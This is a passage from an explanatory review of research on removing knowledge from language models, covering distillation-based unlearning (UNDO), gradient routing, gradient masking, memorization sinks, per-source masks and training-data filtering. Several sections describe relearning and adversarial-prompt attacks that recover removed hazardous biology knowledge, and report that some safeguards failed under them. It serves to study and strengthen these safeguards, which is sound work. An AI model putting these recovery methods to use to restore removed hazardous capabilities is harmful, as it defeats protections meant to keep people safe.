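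Lee and colleagues then used unlearned models as teachers, since a developer would not have the comparison model. They tried gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains a model to assign equal probability to every token on unwanted text. MaxEnt lowered accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1%, and on addition and subtraction from 88% to 80%. To test relearning, they trained each model for 500 steps at ten learning rates and recorded the best result. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and some relearned nearly as slowly as the comparison model.

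RMU in arithmetic gave the weakest result. It left 7% accuracy on multiplication and division and only 62% on addition and subtraction, and the student distilled from it relearned faster than the other students. A blog post, also titled *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, describes a worse case, in which a small story-writing model was trained not to write about trees but its student was vulnerable to relearning. Suppressed knowledge can pass to the student through small differences in the teacher's probabilities. For example, a teacher with suppressed knowledge of a company's data centers in two cities may give both cities some probability whenever a text mentions one of the centers, and the student can learn both locations from this.

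In the Korean experiment, half of all the training tokens were Korean, a far larger share than any single subject gets in an ordinary model, and the capability could still be removed without coming back quickly. But Korean is easy to tell apart from English, and predicting English depends little on it, so the experiment shows that heavy exposure does not prevent removal when a capability overlaps little with what the model keeps.

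### Partial noise and the cost in computation

The students trained for as many steps as the original models, so this version saved no training compared with starting over. But it reduced labeling, because the unlearning step needed labels for less than 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering would have required sorting all of it.

To reduce the computation, Lee and colleagues damaged the unlearned model instead of discarding it, then repaired it by distillation. They call this UNDO (unlearn, noise, distill on outputs). The damaged weights are

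θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

where θ holds the unlearned weights and N is random noise. The number α sets how much of the old weights to replace, and β scales the noise. With α = 0 the model is unchanged, and with α = β = 1 it is entirely random. The damaged model then copies the undamaged one until it regains 95% of its performance on the retained material.

More damage made relearning slower but took longer to repair. In the language test, the relationship was roughly linear. About 30% of the computation needed for retraining gave about half of retraining's extra resistance to relearning, and the strongest settings matched retraining's resistance with 60% to 80% of the computation. In the arithmetic test, the benefit was substantial only when α was at least 0.55. The maximum possible resistance was also limited there, since even the comparison model reached about 50% accuracy on multiplication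 and division in the relearning test.

The method was less convincing on hazardous knowledge in Gemma 2 2B, which Google had trained on 2 trillion tokens. Lee and colleagues had enough computation to repair the model with only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the original number. With α = 0.25, the model relearned biology and computer security more slowly, but its MMLU score fell from 0.55 to 0.49, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. With α = 0.6, the setting they had used to compare methods on language and arithmetic, the MMLU score recovered only to 0.25, the score expected from guessing. A developer with more computation might do better, but these results do not show how much would be needed.

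### Whether durable removal has to be expensive

One of the researchers has since argued that there may be no way to remove a capability permanently with little compute. On this view, training builds weights that are useful for prediction, and each part of the resulting structure supports many behaviors. A capability is a consequence of that structure and not a separate module, so removing it permanently means rebuilding the structure, which takes more compute the more of it has to change. Methods that use little compute would then only suppress behavior, which may be enough against a casual user but not against someone who can retrain the model.

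In the discussion below *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a commenter named Fabien, evidently Fabien Roger, had already objected to how much computation UNDO uses. He called 30% of the computation for half the resistance "brutally expensive", and guessed that noise aimed at the right weights could achieve nearly full resistance with 1% of pretraining computation. The researchers agreed that targeted noise was promising. They expected it to work best for narrow capabilities stored in few places, such as single facts, and less well for something like deception, which combines several abilities.

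The percentages may also overstate how much computation distillation needs. Another commenter had expected full distillation to take about a tenth of the computation used for pretraining, but in these experiments it took about as much as pretraining. The researchers were also surprised, and suggested they had stopped pretraining too early or chosen a poor setting for distillation.

Fabien also questioned whether unlearning adds much, since a developer could train a classifier on the same few labels and use it to filter the data. The researchers answered that unlearning lets a developer check that the behavior is gone before distilling, while with filtering the developer can see the effects only after training.

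Sondej and colleagues' results are some evidence against the pessimistic view, because a few minutes of selective editing had a lasting effect on pretrained knowledge. But they used a different relearning test from Lee and colleagues, so nobody knows whether such an edit would resist relearning as well as a newly initialized student model does.

The pessimistic argument also does not prove that no edit after training could work. The experiment with copied outputs shows that matching a retrained model's outputs is not enough, but an editing method could use other information, such as which weights respond to the unwanted text. The strongest form of the claim, that no method can remove the capability, is false for Korean and multiplication in these small models. However, removal there takes 60% to 80% of the computation of retraining, which does not meet the requirement that it take far less.

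## Training a model so that knowledge can be removed later

Nearly all the methods described so far start from a model trained in the ordinary way, with every text updating every weight. A developer who decides before training what might have to be removed can instead control which weights learn from which text. This is also a good test of whether heavy reinforcement makes clean removal impossible. If knowledge becomes entangled because of ordinary training rather than learning itself, a model trained differently should be equally capable and the knowledge should be cleanly removable. Otherwise, the model should learn badly or the knowledge should still be hard to remove.

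### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, trained language models in three steps:

1. Expand: they added new neurons with random weights to some of the layers.
2. Route: they trained the model on all the text, but on chosen tokens in the forget text they lowered the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes to below zero. The new neurons therefore did most of the learning on those tokens.
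3. Ablate: they deleted the new neurons and trained the model very briefly on retained text to repair the damage.

One test of gradient routing used a model with 28 million weights and a collection of children's stories. The stories to be forgotten were those that mentioned a tree, forest or woodland, about 20% of the total. When all of these stories were labeled, the model that best resisted relearning was one trained from the start without them. When some were unlabeled, gradient routing did better than leaving out only the labeled ones. Gradient routing also raised the loss on the other stories, and the increase grew with the amount of text routed.

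Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage to an effect they call absorption. Routing a limited set of examples to the new neurons creates features there that are useful for a broader task. Those features then help predict related unlabeled text, which leaves less error for the other neurons to learn from. A simple example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose there are two possible next tokens and the new neurons already give the correct one a logit 3 higher than the other. Its probability p is then about 0.95, and the loss gradient for all the other weights is proportional to 1 − p, or about 0.05. Without the new neurons, p would start at 0.5 and the gradient would be about ten times as large.

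Absorption can spread beyond the routed examples. In a model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to one entry of the internal representation. After training, that entry was also linked to "Oregon", "Sacramento" and "Los".

Removal was less clean in a model with 700 million weights. The researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to a small group of neurons. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on text about hazardous biology, but by 1.94 on ordinary educational web text. After the researchers briefly trained the model on ordinary text to repair it and retrained it on two biology passages, the loss was still 0.18 higher on the hazardous biology text and 0.03 higher on the ordinary text. The virology knowledge was partly separate, but the rest of the model also depended on the deleted neurons.

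### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues reserve a small part of every layer from the start. At each training step, the label of the text determines what the reserved weights do:

| Training text | Reserved weights during prediction | Weights the text updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as forget data | on | only the reserved ones |
| Unlabeled | on | all |
| Labeled as retain data | off | only the others |

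After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Some of the retained text has already trained the rest of the network to work without these weights, so removing them should do less damage.

The original version of gradient routing blocks gradients from flowing back through the ordinary neurons. This also changes the gradients that earlier layers receive, and forget text can still update the weights that carry a layer's output onward. Shilov and colleagues instead compute all the gradients as usual and discard the unwanted ones just before updating the weights.

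They first removed Spanish from a model with 64 million weights, trained on the same children's stories in English and Spanish. Spanish made up about 60% of the 1.2 billion training tokens because the tokenizer splits Spanish words into more pieces. The part of the model reserved for Spanish was one in 32 attention heads and one in 32 MLP units. Even with 1% of the Spanish stories unlabeled, deleting this part left the loss on Spanish almost as high as in a model never trained on Spanish. Performance on English fell slightly, to about the level that a model trained on 99% filtered data had reached after four fifths of its training. A capability that took up more than half of training could therefore be confined to about 3% of these components. However, the two languages overlap little, as in the distillation experiment with Korean.

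Missing labels did little harm. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label and so updated all the weights. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabeled text's effect had leaked into the remaining weights. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabeled. It was lower in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million weights. With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns from a document the filter misses as it does from any other.

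To check whether absorption was responsible, Shilov and colleagues turned off all masking and measured the gradients from Spanish and English stories. Spanish stories produced much larger gradients on the reserved weights than English stories did. On the other weights, the gradients were similar in size, only slightly larger for English. Gradient size therefore does not fully explain the low leakage, and the researchers suspect that direction matters too.

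### Biology on Wikipedia

The subjects in an encyclopedia overlap more than two languages do. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, with biology as the forget set. They compared masking with two kinds of filtering. The weak filter left out biology articles, and the strict filter also left out medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table shows each model's final loss in terms of computation. A figure of 38% means an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 38% less computation than its full training used.

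| Method | Biology | Adjacent subjects | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative figures arise because the filtered models used the freed computation to read more general text.

Masking removed more biology than either filter, probably because the reserved weights absorbed some of the unlabeled biology in medical and chemical articles. But the loss in adjacent subjects was also high, at 38%. Leaving out the biology articles caused a 7% loss there, so masking must account for most of the 38%. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, because medical articles need some of the biology being removed.

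The removal held up well in the relearning test described earlier, where the masked model needed 92 million tokens of biology, as many as the strictly filtered model. The masked model's worse general performance could have inflated this figure, so the researchers repeated the test against filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same general loss. The masked model's biology loss fell faster than the weakly filtered model's at first, then followed the same course. Some of the biology was therefore easier to recover than if the model had never read it, but most was not.

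A developer might also want to keep the undeleted model for trusted users. With the settings above, that model was poor at biology, with a penalty of 85%, because a few units had to learn nearly all of it. Enlarging the reserved part and letting biology text also update the embeddings and some MLP weights reduced this penalty to 30%. These changes also made removal less complete, lowering the penalty after deletion from 99% to 88%.

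### Why strict separation can fail

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal and colleagues tried a stricter separation on the story data they had used to identify entanglement in ordinary training. Repeated stories could update only a set of memorization neurons in the MLPs, and all other stories could update only the remaining neurons. The model learned more slowly than an ordinary one and was clearly worse at predicting new stories. Switching off the memorization neurons made these predictions even worse, and this extra damage grew as training continued.

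Learning was slow because strict separation prevented the general neurons from learning grammar and common plots from the repeated stories. The dependence grew because both groups of neurons were on whenever the model made a prediction, even though they trained on different stories. Suppose the correct output for an ordinary story is 1, and the memorization neurons happen to contribute 0.3. Training stops adjusting the general neurons once they contribute 0.7, so deleting the memorization neurons leaves an output of 0.7. Ghosal and colleagues prove a similar result for a two-layer linear network, which after deletion does not match a network trained without the memorized example.

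This helps explain why Shilov and colleagues switch off the reserved weights for some of the retained text. They also confirmed that the original gradient routing can make training inefficient. On Wikipedia, a model trained with it finished with about the same losses as a weakly filtered model had a fifth of the way through training.

### Memorization Sinks

Ghosal and colleagues' alternative allows training on any text to update the general neurons. It also adds a pool of extra neurons, called sinks, only some of which are active for each text. A fixed rule uses the text's identification number to choose its sinks, so every copy of a text uses the same ones. After training, the developer deletes the whole pool.

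The general neurons can also memorize, but they store less because other texts interfere with what they learn. In the main experiment, each text switched on 30% of the sinks, so out of 100 other texts, about 30 disturb any given sink, while all 100 disturb a general neuron. What the sinks learn about a repeated story therefore lasts longer, and they come to predict the story well. The gradient on the story then shrinks, and later training on other texts gradually erases what the general neurons had memorized. Grammar stays in the general neurons because almost every text strengthens it again.

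In the small experiment, the model without its sinks predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from nearly zero to about two thirds of the loss in a model that had not memorized them, so much of the memorization was gone, but not all of it.

The larger tests used models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, trained on 1 and 2 billion tokens of mostly web text with some repeated children's stories mixed in. Deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on the repeated stories and the loss on new ones. On new stories, the models did about as well as ordinary models and at least as well as models that had read each story only once. They had therefore kept the general benefit of repetition while losing much of their ability to recite the repeated stories. Ghosal and colleagues did not test whether relearning or adversarial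 prompts could bring the stories back.

The sinks made a bigger difference when there were more copies of each story, about 20. An ordinary model also memorizes more with that many copies, so there is more to remove. Still, the result conflicts with the idea that extra copies make a text harder to separate.

Consistent identification numbers mattered more. The method still worked when up to 10% of the copies had a wrong number, but at 50% it isolated much less of the memorization. The model trained on the same stories equally often in both cases, but the wrong numbers spread each story's copies over different sinks, so only the general neurons were trained on every copy.

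### A mask for every source

Memorization Sinks cannot remove one text and keep another, because the developer deletes the whole pool of sinks. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal and colleagues changed this by giving every source its own mask, a list of the sinks that are on when the model reads that source. They call such models NULLs. A random number generator produces the mask from the source's name, so the developer does not have to store millions of masks.

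The main model had 1 billion weights and was trained on about 6 million Wikipedia articles, seven times each, with each article treated as a separate source. Each MLP layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article used 100 of the sinks. Any two articles, even on the same subject, had an average of 1.25 sinks in common per layer (100 × 100 / 8,000), although about 75,000 articles shared each sink. Sources can therefore share sinks, as long as each source uses a different combination.

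To remove an article, the developer stops using its mask. In the tests, the model used the mask of the most similar other article instead. The researchers scored each fact by dividing the model's probability for the correct answer by its average probability for several plausible wrong answers, after adjusting for length. They counted a fact as known if this score was above 1.

Without an article's mask, the model closely matched the retrained model described earlier. It lost the facts it could have learned only from that article and kept the rest. Gradient ascent and NPO, applied to an ordinary model, damaged facts shared with similar articles about as quickly as facts specific to the target article.

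The separation did not measurably reduce general ability. Average accuracy on four standard tests was 56.0%, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size. In a smaller experiment on a quarter of Wikipedia, the researchers varied the number of sinks per article from 50 to 250. The average ratio for article-specific facts rose from about 1 to 5.8 with the right mask on, but showed no consistent change with the mask off. The model could therefore store a fact much more strongly without making it harder to remove.

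### The Harry Potter test

Ghosal and colleagues also trained a model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books. They sorted the web text into 5,000 groups by subject and treated the books as one more source. For comparison, they trained a model of the same size on the web text alone.

With the books' mask off, the model matched the comparison model in its loss on the books and on 200 fill-in questions about them. Given the opening sentence of the series, it continued with a passage about a city council. Adversarial prompts optimized to bring out the text worked no better on it than on the comparison model. When the researchers trained both models on part of the books, the loss on the rest fell at about the same rate. The same training undid NPO on an ordinary model within ten steps.

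These tests switched the mask off but left the weights in place. Anyone who had the weights and the rule for generating masks could presumably switch the books' sinks back on. A developer can prevent this by permanently setting those sinks to zero, but in the Wikipedia model every other article would also lose an average of 1.25 of its 100 sinks in each layer. One deletion would probably do little harm, but after about 60, the remaining articles would have lost more than half of their sinks.

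### Knowledge that many sources repeat

The sinks isolate what is particular to a source, while the shared neurons store what many sources reinforce. This is the right behavior when a publisher asks a developer to remove one article, but it means the design cannot remove the most widely supported facts.

Suppose 50 articles state a fact and a developer later wants to remove the fact. Retraining without those articles might remove it. Switching off all 50 masks probably would not, because each article has its own sinks and the fact has collected in the shared neurons. If the developer had grouped the articles as one source before training, they would have used the same sinks, and the fact could have collected there. In the Harry Potter test, all seven books had the same mask, so a character who appears in every book could still be stored in the sinks.

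What a developer can remove therefore depends on how they divided the data before training. Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to handle a request that doesn't match any of the sources. The same text might need to be grouped by publisher for a copyright claim, by document for a privacy request, and by subject for the removal of virology.

Where knowledge ends up in these models depends on more than the number of exposures. A text repeated 128 times under one number can end up largely in its sinks, while a fact stated once in each of 128 articles would tend to end up in the shared neurons.

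### Labels for a whole subject

A developer who wants to remove a subject instead of a source can give that subject its own part of the network. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added small modules to each MLP layer for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Training on text about one of these subjects always updated that subject's module, and half the time it also updated the rest of the network. The researchers switched on a random module for a fifth of the ordinary batches so that the rest of the model would work with or without it.

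One training run produced a model that could be used with any combination of its modules. At 800 million weights, it came close to models trained separately on filtered data, in both the knowledge it kept and the knowledge it lost. When trained further on the forget data, it resisted relearning much better than a model unlearned after training, although this test used only about 500,000 tokens per subject. Models of up to 5 billion weights, the largest trained, also stayed close to filtered ones.

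The method's main advantage appeared when the researchers removed half of the labels. They measured a model's knowledge of the forgotten subjects as the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. This share was 0.85 after filtering and 0.60 with the modules switched off, so absorption evidently works for realistic subjects too. But at 0.60 the model still has much of its ability to predict such text, and some of that must be general language ability.

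The training data contained only 1% as much text on the four subjects combined as on everything else, so the experiment provides little evidence about heavily practiced capabilities. Roland and colleagues also warn that it may be impossible for any method to separate capabilities that overlap substantially.

### Filtering the training data

Filtering the training data keeps the knowledge out of the model, so it doesn't have to be removed later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological weapons, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A more careful version, used in the final stage, passed the flagged documents to a classifier. The filtering took less than 1% of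 the computation used for training.

The filtered models scored near chance on questions about hazardous biology when they had to judge each answer separately, and they showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a trained model's internal representations of harmful text. It quickly failed when the researchers trained the model further on harmless Wikipedia text, while the filtered models did not change.

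But when the researchers supplied a scientific abstract that contained the answer, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Filtering had removed specific facts but left the more central skill of reading and using biology, presumably because the models had learned that skill from the rest of the data. No defense the researchers tested withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied passages.

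Much of what such a filter discards is harmless. Shilov and colleagues cite a precision of 44% for the hazardous-biology classifier, so more than half of the documents it flagged did not belong in the forget set. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, reduced this waste by filtering individual tokens. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and tried to keep out medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. They used a small classifier to mark the medical tokens, then either ignored the loss on those tokens or replaced them with a placeholder.

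At the same loss on medical text, filtering tokens did less damage to biology than filtering whole documents. The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about a 30th. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than the ordinary model on biology and about as well on other subjects. The model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as many tokens of further training as one treated with RMU to get back to the ordinary model's loss on medical text.

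Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models. Roland and colleagues saw the same trend and suggest that a small model improves on medical text mostly by learning general language, which it can get from any text. A larger model also learns medicine itself, which filtering prevents. The trend might not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a very capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from examples in its prompt.

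Here too, even a small increase in label errors made filtering much less effective, as Rathi and Radford found by flipping some of the classifier's labels at random. A developer can compensate by removing every token that might be medical, but the model then loses more of everything else.

Filtering the training data for a new removal request means training a new model, which unlearning was meant to avoid. It also requires a boundary around the unwanted text. A usable boundary can be drawn around medicine, although it would also take in some biology, but none can be drawn around grammar. Reserving neurons for grammar would face the same difficulty, because almost all text would be labeled as grammar and the reserved neurons would have to do most of the model's computation. Cloud and colleagues note in a footnote that, in general, removing a capability may necessarily harm others entangled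 with it, and they claim only that routing could make this tradeoff less severe.
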